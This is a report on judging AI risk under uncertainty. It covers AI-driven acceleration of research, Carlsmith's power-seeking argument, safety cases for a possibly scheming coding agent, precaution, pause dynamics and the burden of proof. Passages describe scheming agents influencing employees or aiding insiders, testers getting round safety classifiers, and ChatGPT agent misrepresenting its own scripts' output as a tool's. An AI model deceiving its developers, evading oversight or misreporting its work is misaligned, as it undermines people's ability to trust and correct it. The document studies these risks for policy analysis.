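Some of the remaining work may be impossible for any researcher to speed up. Experiments need chips, and training a large model takes months. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, thought that automated researchers might overcome both obstacles, for example by running smaller experiments or by improving existing models instead of training new ones. That would be less plausible if results from small experiments often failed to hold for large models. A company could check this in its own records, and could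 also compare what its teams achieve with more chips to what they achieve with more agents.

A shortage of good ideas may be another bottleneck. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement, and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed in interviews. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If this becomes common, human judgement will slow research less than it does now.

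Estimates of the total speed-up differ between companies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating parts of it. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Both statements may be true, since AI can improve many parts of a project without greatly shortening the whole. The situation may also have changed in the six weeks between them, or Kavukcuoglu may have described the same facts more generously than the report did.

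METR had access to Anthropic's internal evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but it had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Secrecy is a different obstacle from radical uncertainty, because the evidence exists but outsiders cannot see it.

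### Returns to research effort

Research keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds it up enough to bring the next improvement sooner, so doubling its speed once is not enough. Eth and Davidson described this condition with a quantity usually written *r*, which measures the returns to research. It is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research done on it so far, by people and machines, doubles.

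Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does research twice as fast:

- If *r* is 0.5, each doubling of software quality needs four times as much research as the one before. The researchers have become only twice as fast, so it takes twice as long. Doublings that start at six months then take 12, 24 and 48 months.
- If *r* is 1, each doubling needs twice as much research and the researchers are twice as fast, so every doubling takes six months.
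- If *r* is 2, each doubling needs only about 1.4 times as much research. The doublings take six months, then about 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1.

Taken literally, the last case leads to infinitely many doublings in less than two years, which is impossible. Something would have to slow it down, such as a shortage of chips or a limit on how good software can get. But a few quick doublings could still take a company far beyond its rivals and its own safety tests.

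Eth and Davidson found that the evidence on past software progress was compatible with an *r* above 1, so a runaway was a real possibility even without more chips. That evidence comes from years when people did the research and companies kept adding computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from research effort. OpenAI's faster fall in loss this year doesn't establish whether *r* is above 1 either, because nobody outside the company knows how much additional research and computing power went into it. The estimate of *r* should rise if progress keeps accelerating while a company's supply of chips grows no faster than before, and fall if agents do ever more research but progress stays on its old trend.

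Nobody knows what self-improving AI will eventually be able to do, but people know something about each link. They know least about *r* and the supply of experiments. A company that wanted early warning would learn more by tracking those two than by debating whether self-improvement is possible.

### Multiplying the links

If every link in a chain has a probability, one can multiply them to get the probability of the harm. The best-known attempt is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He divided the danger into six premises about events before 2070, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

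1. Companies can build AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced skills, at an affordable cost (0.65).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems (0.80).
3. It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that people still find attractive to use (0.40).
4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion in damage (0.65).
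5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (0.40).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (0.95).

Multiplying the probabilities in order gives 0.52 after the second premise, 0.21 after the third, 0.14 after the fourth, and about 0.05, or 5%, after the last. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who gave every premise a probability of 0.90 would get 53%.

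The calculation shows which premises are most worth investigating. If research raised the probability of the third or fifth premise from 0.40 to 0.80, the total would double to about 10%, whereas if philosophers proved the sixth premise beyond doubt, the total would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point. A reader who thinks 5% is far too low or too high can also identify the premise whose probability they dispute.

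But splitting a claim into steps can artificially lower its estimated probability. Someone who is 80% sure of a claim might split it into four steps and give each one 90% because she doesn't like to sound certain. Her estimate falls to 66%, though she has learned nothing. To stay at 80%, she would have to give each step about 95%. With ten steps and none above 90%, her estimate could not exceed 35%.

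Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can give the wrong answer when the premises depend on one another. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is hard, each of three premises independently has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct probability that all three are true is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5%. It is higher because if the first premise is true, AI is probably hard to control, which makes the other two more likely.

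Eliezer Yudkowsky called this pair of mistakes the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump roughly an even chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, and by the time he had survived the first few stages, the rest had become much more likely. Silver's reasoning was poor, though one surprising result does not prove that 2% was wrong. Carlsmith, however, made each probability conditional on the earlier premises, so only the first mistake could affect him. A sensible check is to also estimate the whole claim directly and, if the two answers differ, to find out why.

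A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers AI systems that seek power, but not wars between states that use AI or attacks by terrorists who do. If there were three routes, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If all three depended on the same underlying failure, the total could be as low as 5%.

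Listing more routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability, just as listing more required steps can shrink it. If fifty independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 39%. Fifty routes are easy to imagine, so each 1% estimate needs its own evidence.

### A coding agent and a superintelligence

How useful a proposed mechanism can be depends on whether anyone can test its steps. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, applied one method to two very different dangers. They started from safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and asked what a person relying on such an argument would need to understand.

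In the first case, a fictional company makes robots that work alongside people, and its chief executive wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. The danger is that the agent might be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The team can list ways harmful code might reach a robot and add controls at various points. They had hoped to rely on a safety case that Google DeepMind wrote for the same model, but it covers use inside Google and much larger harms. The robot company wants to keep losses below $10 million, while reviewers took DeepMind's threshold to be over $1 billion.

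The team could not make a convincing case for using the agent throughout the company, so they limited its use to product development and added controls. They also narrowed the chief executive's decision to whether to pay for further controls and evidence, leaving the decision about using the agent until later.

In the second case, the team reduced the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to four claims: current techniques can lead to superintelligence, systems made this way will not be aligned with human survival, a misaligned superintelligence will overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure will be final. These claims form a chain, but nobody can list the routes to harm within it, as the team did for the coding agent, because a superintelligent system does not exist.

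Barrett and colleagues attributed the difference to what people can observe. Engineers can check a fully testable system against measurements. If a system exists but they cannot test it in every situation, they have to extrapolate. If the system doesn't exist yet but resembles earlier ones, as a new aircraft or the coding agent does, they can rely on its predecessors and on established theory. Licensing authorities regularly make serious decisions this way. A superintelligence has no predecessors and no mature theory, so people can judge only the quality of the reasoning, using analogies and disputed theories as evidence.

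In the study, a small team tested a method over 12 weeks, using an invented company and little real evidence. The study does not estimate either danger. The team was also too quick to treat systems trained by reinforcement learning as seeking power. It considered this model accurate enough because power helps with most goals. Whether training has that effect, and how strongly, is one of the main points the book's critics dispute.

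Its most useful advice is that developers can sometimes turn an untestable case into a testable one. If they build and release systems in small steps, each new system resembles the last, and they can measure how well their controls work before going further. This helps less if progress comes in large jumps, so the estimate of *r* matters for safety as well as forecasting.

### What a demand for mechanisms misses

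A list of routes may be incomplete even for a system that engineers understand fairly well. Barrett and colleagues compared their coding-agent case with a British government report on insiders who betray their employers and found that they had overlooked some possibilities, such as that the agent might influence employees or help a malicious one gain access to systems. They noticed only because they looked outside their own field. Anyone who had treated the original list as complete would have been too confident.

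Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that each link holds or fails by chance, but an intelligent attacker can choose between routes. If a hospital closes one way into its network, a gang will look for another, so blocking a route that accounted for half of all break-ins may prevent far fewer than half of them. An AI that worked against its developers would pose a harder version of the same problem, which is one way in which the chess comparison is accurate.

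Some harms have no clear causal chain. Companies and governments might hand over one decision after another to AI, each for a good reason, until nobody understands the institutions well enough to take back control. No single step would look like the cause. Researchers can measure this trend, for example by recording how often people overrule automated decisions, but they would miss it if they investigated only sudden failures.

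Insisting on a complete mechanism also favours dangers that are easy to describe. In 1933, Leo Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction, but he knew what to look for, which was enough to justify testing the elements one by one. With self-improving AI, the unknown is how the pace of research will change once AI does nearly all of it. Companies can start measuring changes in that pace now, while AI still leads only about a quarter of the work.

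## Precaution without agreed probabilities

Governments and laboratories often have to make decisions before measurements are available. The best-known advice for such decisions is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved it is real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as a typical example of why such a rule is wanted. Regulators disregarded signs of lung damage because nobody had proved that asbestos caused it, and by the time somebody did, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

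### Threat, evidence and response

Most versions of the precautionary principle have the same structure: if there is enough evidence of a serious enough threat, people should respond in a certain way. To turn this into a usable rule, someone has to specify how serious the threat must be, how much evidence is enough, and what the response is.

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that when there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This rules out an excuse for doing nothing but does not call for action. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, goes further. It says that people should take precautions even if science has not fully established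 cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including inaction. These versions require regulation whenever there is even speculative evidence of a danger to people or the environment, however much the regulation costs. But regulation can also create such dangers. Slow approval of medicines protects some patients from badly tested drugs but leaves others to die without drugs that would have saved them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water can force small water companies to close, and their customers may then dig wells that contain even more arsenic.

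Sunstein thought the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and miss others. They mind losses more than forgone gains, and they tend to assume that nature is harmless and new technology is not. A strong precautionary rule for AI would likewise forbid a laboratory both to release a model that might help terrorists and to withhold a model that might help doctors stop an epidemic.

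He did not object to weaker versions, as long as the response matches the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence regulation.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This reply works for many chemicals but is less convincing for AI, because some people believe that stopping AI could also be catastrophic.

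The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a better answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He points out that requiring a minimum level of evidence of harm does not solve the problem, since the evidence that a precaution would itself do harm may also reach that level. He therefore requires precautions to be proportionate to the threat, as judged by two tests. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass the first test, the less costly should be preferred.

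Suppose a government adopts a rule against anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe. The rule would require a ban on advanced AI, but enforcing a worldwide ban could conceivably start a war, so the rule also forbids the ban. Now suppose the rule applies only when experiments support a mechanism for the catastrophe. If a model has broken into realistic copies of the computers that run a power grid, the rule justifies restricting access to the model. Nobody has comparable evidence that restricting access causes catastrophes, so the rule is consistent because it does not also forbid the restriction.

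According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel recommended choosing a safety target first and then the least demanding standard of evidence that keeps the rule consistent. A precaution with few credible dangers of its own, such as testing, therefore needs little evidence, while one that could do great harm needs much more.

### Preparing for the worst case

Other philosophers have tried to make the principle precise with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used on its own, maximin can lead to absurdly cautious choices. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin requires choosing the first, which means giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

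Stephen Gardiner, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, argued that maximin is reasonable only under four conditions:

1. Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, a requirement that Hansson's tests for mere possibilities help to apply.

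Buying insurance fits these conditions well. The buyer doesn't know whether her house will burn down, could not bear the loss, and will hardly miss the premium. Advanced AI may meet the first and third conditions, and the fourth if someone can support a proposed mechanism for the harm. The second is doubtful, because a person with Alzheimer's disease, for example, may care a great deal about a cure that AI might help to find. The cautious option must also guarantee its minimum outcome, which a halt in one country may not do.

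Steel thought Gardiner's conditions made the decision too easy. Nearly every decision rule recommends a precaution that requires almost no sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so the case gives little guidance on which rule to follow when precautions require large sacrifices. That is a serious weakness when applying Gardiner's rule to AI, where people disagree mainly about how much they would have to sacrifice to be cautious.

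### A decision table

Suppose a government must choose whether to let AI development proceed, delay it while researchers work on safety, or halt it for good. The numbers below are invented, and zero stands for life without more advanced AI.

| Option | AI proves benign | AI proves dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delay | 80 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
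| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin favors halting, because its worst outcome is 0. Regret is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff any option would have given in the same circumstances. If AI proves benign, the regret is 100 for halting and 20 for delaying. If AI proves dangerous, delaying yields 50 less than halting. Minimax regret, which favors the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, therefore favors delay.

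Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, and they often disagree. Hansson's example is a lake that seems to be dying. A chemical might save it but would harm animals that drink from it, and scientists disagree about whether the lake will die unless treated, recover by itself, or die even if treated. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favors leaving the lake alone. The largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so minimax regret favors treatment. Some writers prefer minimax regret because it gives weight to lost benefits. Hansson preferred maximin because he thought precaution meant avoiding the worst outcome.

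Calculating expected value does require a probability. If *p* is the probability that AI proves dangerous, proceeding is worth 100 − 1,100*p*, delaying is worth 80 − 130*p*, and halting is worth 0. Proceeding is best if *p* is below 20/970, or about 2%. Delaying is best between that and 80/130, or about 62%, and halting is best above 62%.

Two people who put the probability of danger at 5% and 50% can therefore agree to delay without settling which of them is right. A person whose credence is a range from 10% to 40% can also choose delay without narrowing the range. If "dangerous" meant extinction, delay would be the better choice at Irving's estimate of 50% and at the 3% given by the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament, but proceeding would be better at the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

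Different payoffs can change the choice as much as different probabilities:

- If the delay achieves little, so that a dangerous AI still costs 900, delay is never the best option. Proceeding is best below about 9% and halting above it. Minimax regret switches to halting.
- If the catastrophe is a hundred times worse, and delay still prevents 95% of the harm, delay is best only between about 0.02% and 1.6%. Above that, halting is best.
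- If halting costs 60 when AI is dangerous, perhaps because a less careful country builds it instead, halting does not have the highest expected value at any probability. Even maximin now chooses delay.

In the last case, changing one cell by 60 points reverses the choice under the most cautious rule. People who support a permanent halt therefore need good reasons to think that it would keep everyone safe, as well as that AI is dangerous. Under radical uncertainty the payoffs are guesses too, and the table may lack a column for an outcome nobody has considered. The table is still useful for finding which guesses affect the decision.

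### Policies that survive being wrong

Analysts who use robust decision making assume that some of those guesses will be wrong. They test each policy in many possible futures, look for the ones in which it fails, and revise it. They want a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across the whole range of credible assumptions, even if another policy would do better in the most likely future. If a government accepts any policy that never loses more than 100 and keeps at least half the benefits of a benign AI, delay is the only policy in the table that qualifies.

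Planning for the most likely future can go badly wrong. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not account for a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms can spread. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason for governments to prepare for AI crises without first ranking them by likelihood.

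They collected scenarios involving loss of control over AI, dangerous concentrations of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. To avoid picking only familiar stories, they varied the scenarios, for example by including both intended and unintended harm. They then asked which government capabilities would help in each scenario, whether the government could use them in time, and whether using them would do damage. Finally, they ranked the capabilities under several decision rules.

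Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The main exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright, which ranked containing a deployed model first. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that a government might be able to start preparing before it agrees on how likely the dangers are or how much risk to accept. Their pilot is weak evidence for this, because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Most of the rules also require a capability to be at least moderately effective, so some agreement between them is built in. The practical advice is still sensible, because knowing who has the authority to shut down a data centre helps a government in many different emergencies.

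### The value of being able to stop

A robust policy often works because it leaves people free to change course, a benefit economists call option value. Suppose a reliable test at the end of the delay would reveal whether the AI is dangerous, and the government would halt if so. Delay would then be worth 80 if the AI is benign and 0, instead of −50, if it is dangerous. Delay would have a higher expected value than halting at once unless danger was certain.

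Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, which postpones a technology's benefits, from learning by doing, which may irreversibly expand a dangerous technology. They model a company that is more willing to take risks than society is and may know more than the regulator. They prove that a speed limit which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and whatever appetite for risk the model allows it. If the company goes more slowly than the limit, it does so because it sees a benefit in waiting, and society then benefits too. The regulator never has a reason to abandon the policy partway through.

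Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof doesn't specify how fast the limit should be, and they assume that the regulator can observe and enforce it. They judged the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments" premature in hindsight, arguing that stronger systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal. The second reason is better than the first. The absence of significant harm doesn't show that building the systems was a wise risk, but waiting might not have produced the same knowledge.

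The value of stopping to test also depends on the tests. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) modelled tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with a 5% risk passes 95% of the time and one with a 95% risk passes 5% of the time, so a single pass is strong evidence that a system is the safer of the two. But systems with risks of 10% and 20% pass 90% and 80% of the time, so one pass hardly distinguishes them. Bostrom concluded that developers should launch sooner if tests go well and wait if they go badly, rather than fix a launch date in advance. This helps only if the people in charge let the results change their plans.

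### What caution costs

Bostrom also argued against long delays. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people die every day. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if a superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

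That figure depends on the 1,400 years and on comparing a launch now with no launch ever. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. In most of Bostrom's models where developers choose when to launch, the best option was no delay or a modest delay, ideally taken after a capable system exists and researchers can study it. He summarized this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but added that the analysis did not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström nevertheless read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

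The daily deaths are a reason not to delay AI, but a short delay can still be justified. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Even if AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it launched, a one-year delay would, in expectation, save more of the people now alive than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by nearly eight percentage points.

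Caution can also concentrate power. To enforce a pause, a government must be able to find and stop anyone training large models. Bostrom warned that the apparatus needed for this could push a country towards totalitarianism, and that an exemption for national security could put AI under military control, with less public oversight and a greater danger of coups. A lasting dictatorship would also be a catastrophe, so a precautionary rule must take that risk into account. The danger depends on how the pause is enforced, since inspecting a few huge data centres requires much less power over people than monitoring every computer.

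A country that pauses alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a leading country with a rival six months behind. When the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because it had been getting 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries and has less to copy as the gap closes. Some rules for the leader's own companies, such as a monthly limit on risk, make the leader safer but raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in the process, when the rival can catch up and have very capable systems of its own. The figures come from an invented scenario based partly on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate how a pause could backfire but not how likely that is.

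### Can a pause be undone?

Irving's case for a pause relies on the claim that a pause is easier to correct than extinction. The claim is true, but a pause is not fully reversible. Repealing the law that imposed it would not bring back people who died waiting for a treatment or restore a lost lead over a rival.

A pause may also never end. Bostrom thought this least likely when a leading company pauses on its own, because the pause loses its purpose once a competitor catches up. A strict worldwide ban is the best way to avoid handing the lead to a rival, but it is also the most likely to become permanent, because no other country could carry on and show what people were missing.

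An agreement may become unstable even if both sides want to keep it. In Gan's model, two countries stop improving their models but keep acquiring computing power, which doubles every six months, so a country that cheated could reach the agreed limit in less and less time. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start, but less than six after two years. The other country would have less time to notice and respond, so both would have to spend more on monitoring. In the main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Doubling the cost of monitoring makes the agreement unworkable from the first day, while halving it extends the agreement to about 32 months, which is still shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed.

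After a two-year pause, companies would have 16 times as much computing power, which also makes the restart more dangerous if they use all of it at once. Gan (2026) pointed out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that they could use the extra computing power for safety instead. A laboratory that restarts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power rather than half, which frees the rest for safety research and customers. A pause is therefore safer if a speed limit on development follows it.

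A pause removes the danger of moving to a stronger model, but the models already in use stay dangerous, so a pause is not useful merely because it is long. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times safer to keep the monthly risk within the permitted limit. Even if the laboratory used all its computing power for safety, this would take about 17 months at the assumed rate of progress. Development may take no more than 30 months, including a year's delay. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both the risk and the delay within their limits. Nobody has measured how productive it is, so a government that has no idea can promise to limit the risk or the delay, but it cannot guarantee both.

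### When uncertainty supports caution

Not knowing what AI will do is a reason for caution if the feared harm is realistic, hard to undo and much worse than the losses the precaution would cause. The precaution must not create an equally serious danger for which the evidence is just as good. In the time it takes, it must also protect people or help them learn something they will act on.

Training models in stages, with tests between them, can meet these conditions. Isolating a new model, practising how to shut it down, and agreeing in advance who will respond to an accident can meet them too. Such measures sacrifice little if AI proves benign, and they leave a government free to speed up or stop later. A pause of a few months can also meet the conditions if researchers have specific work to do in that time. It helps if the government sets an end date and extends the pause only if new evidence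 justifies it.

Radical uncertainty alone does not justify a long worldwide halt, because such a halt may itself do irreversible harm. Supporters of a halt need evidence that AI is likely to be dangerous, or that slower development would not reveal the danger in time. Irving's worry about supervision is a reason to believe the second claim. If a system can hide its faults until it is too powerful to correct, proceeding in stages may end as badly as proceeding at full speed, which leaves only a choice between proceeding and halting. With the payoffs in the original table, halting is then better if the probability of danger is above about 9%, so people would still have to argue about the probability.

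## The burden of proof in company and government decisions

When people disagree about a danger and the evidence does not settle the question, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a laboratory tests a new model and still cannot tell whether it would help a terrorist. Given those results, the laboratory may release the model if critics have to show that it is dangerous, but not if the laboratory has to show that it is safe.

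Governments deciding how to respond to AI risks face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may act too late to prevent serious harm if they wait for conclusive data, but acting early may entrench measures that do not work or, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, inhibit innovation. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and leave governments to decide which mistake would be worse.

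David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a similar dilemma in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it and changing it is expensive. Both dilemmas are worst when the only choices are a sweeping measure and no measure. Less sweeping measures are usually available, and two AI companies chose one in 2025.

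### Two decisions made without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required them for any model that Anthropic had not yet found to be far enough below that level of ability. The company had therefore given itself the burden of showing that weaker safeguards were enough.

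Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic established that Opus 4 did not need the next, still stricter level of safeguards, but had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the lower threshold. It noted that determining this takes longer as models get closer to a threshold.

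The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that monitor users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They need extra computing power, which Anthropic called moderate, and they sometimes block legitimate questions, so vetted organisations can apply for exemptions. Testers found a few potential ways round the classifiers, and Anthropic found remedies. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. It kept the option of returning to weaker safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

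OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI rated the system "High" for biological and chemical capability, which it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI also said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this.

The test results were mixed. On 108 questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, the agent did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. When the agent could not install a biological design tool, it wrote its own scripts and misrepresented their output as the tool's. Seven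 experts who each spent three to five hours with the agent thought it could greatly help researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought a beginner would still need practical skills, and that some of the agent's errors could delay even a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI explained that each recent improvement might look minor, but several together could take a model over the threshold. This reasoning avoids the mistake of comparing each model only with its predecessor. The rating also changed what OpenAI had to prove, because if a company cannot rule out that its model has a dangerous skill, its claim that the product is safe depends on evidence that the safeguards work.

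Bengio and colleagues reported that major developers released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Later evidence has not settled whether those models needed the safeguards. In August, OpenAI rated a version of GPT-5 as needing the same precautions, again without definitive evidence that it could give novices such help. The two trials of AI help for novices in biology gave mixed results, and neither measured whether the safeguards had stopped anyone from making a weapon.

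### "Not ruled out" and "shown"

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it at least doubles a novice's chance of succeeding at a laboratory task. In the laboratory trial with novices, the 95% range for this factor ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial neither showed nor ruled out a doubling. Because the range includes factors below 1, the trial also did not show that chatbots helped at all.

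OpenAI's rating is easy to misread. Fortune (2025) reported that the rating meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which OpenAI had said it could not establish. The opposite mistake is to conclude from the lack of definitive evidence that the model is harmless.

A company may also fail to rule out a danger only because it has done little testing. If a model fails at a dangerous task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would fail every time in about 5% of such tests. After 300 failures out of 300, that limit falls to 1%. The burden of proof affects how much companies find out, because a company that must use costly safeguards until it rules out the danger has a reason to test more. If it needs safeguards only once somebody has shown the danger, it may save money by not testing.

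Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argued that claims of safety should carry the heavier burden of proof, and that they need stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible a failure would be. One of his comparisons was with commercial aviation, where designers aim for a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Confirming that rate through test flights alone would take about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a catastrophe. Navaie did not propose the same target for AI, and he accepted that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe in every situation. A government that demanded such proof would in effect ban these systems. It could more reasonably ask for evidence that a particular safeguard prevents a particular harm.

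It also matters who checks the evidence. A company that judges whether it has met its own burden of proof can lower the standard whenever it becomes inconvenient. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small, and he classified the papers alone.

### Matching the evidence to the cost

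A measure is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost. If a measure costs *C* and would prevent a share *e* of a harm of size *L*, it is worthwhile when the probability of the harm is above *C*/(*eL*).

For example, suppose a biological attack would cost $10 billion. Classifiers that cost $20 million and would prevent half of such attacks are worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 0.4%. Withdrawing the model, at a cost of $2 billion, is worthwhile only above 20%, even if it would prevent every attack. Test results that fail to rule out the danger may well justify a probability of 0.4%, but they would rarely justify 20%. An attack could cost far more than $10 billion, which would lower both thresholds, and under radical uncertainty people will dispute all these numbers. But for the same danger, a measure that costs more per unit of harm prevented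 always needs more evidence.

Courts already vary the standard of evidence in this way. American police need probable cause to get a search warrant. A person who sues for damages must show that the claim is more likely true than not, and a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A mistaken search usually does less damage than a mistaken conviction, and a search also produces evidence. Safety tests are like searches in both respects.

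### Restricting people on contested beliefs

Anthropic and OpenAI were making decisions about their own products. Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticised forecasts of extinction on statistical grounds, accepted that such forecasts may help companies. They objected to governments using them to restrict other people. Their argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* can be set out in three steps:

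1. A state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. Reasonable people can reject any current estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction.
3. So a state should not use those estimates to restrict AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of a ban on releasing models that anyone can download. Many people and companies benefit from these models, and a government would have to convince them to make a sacrifice because of a speculative future danger. They thought a government especially needs a good explanation when a policy requires large sacrifices, and much larger ones from some people than from others.

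One reply is that when a government permits a risk, it lets some people impose that risk on others. If a company releases a model that might help someone start an epidemic, the people who might catch the disease have not agreed to the risk. A government that allows the release relies on the belief that the model is safe enough, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson proposed that everyone has a right, though not an absolute one, not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions.

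If that right were absolute, anyone with a groundless fear could veto their neighbours' actions. Hansson therefore allowed exceptions when a risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Traffic is a plausible example, since most people who face danger from other drivers also benefit from roads. Whether AI qualifies depends on how people share its benefits and dangers, as well as on how dangerous it is.

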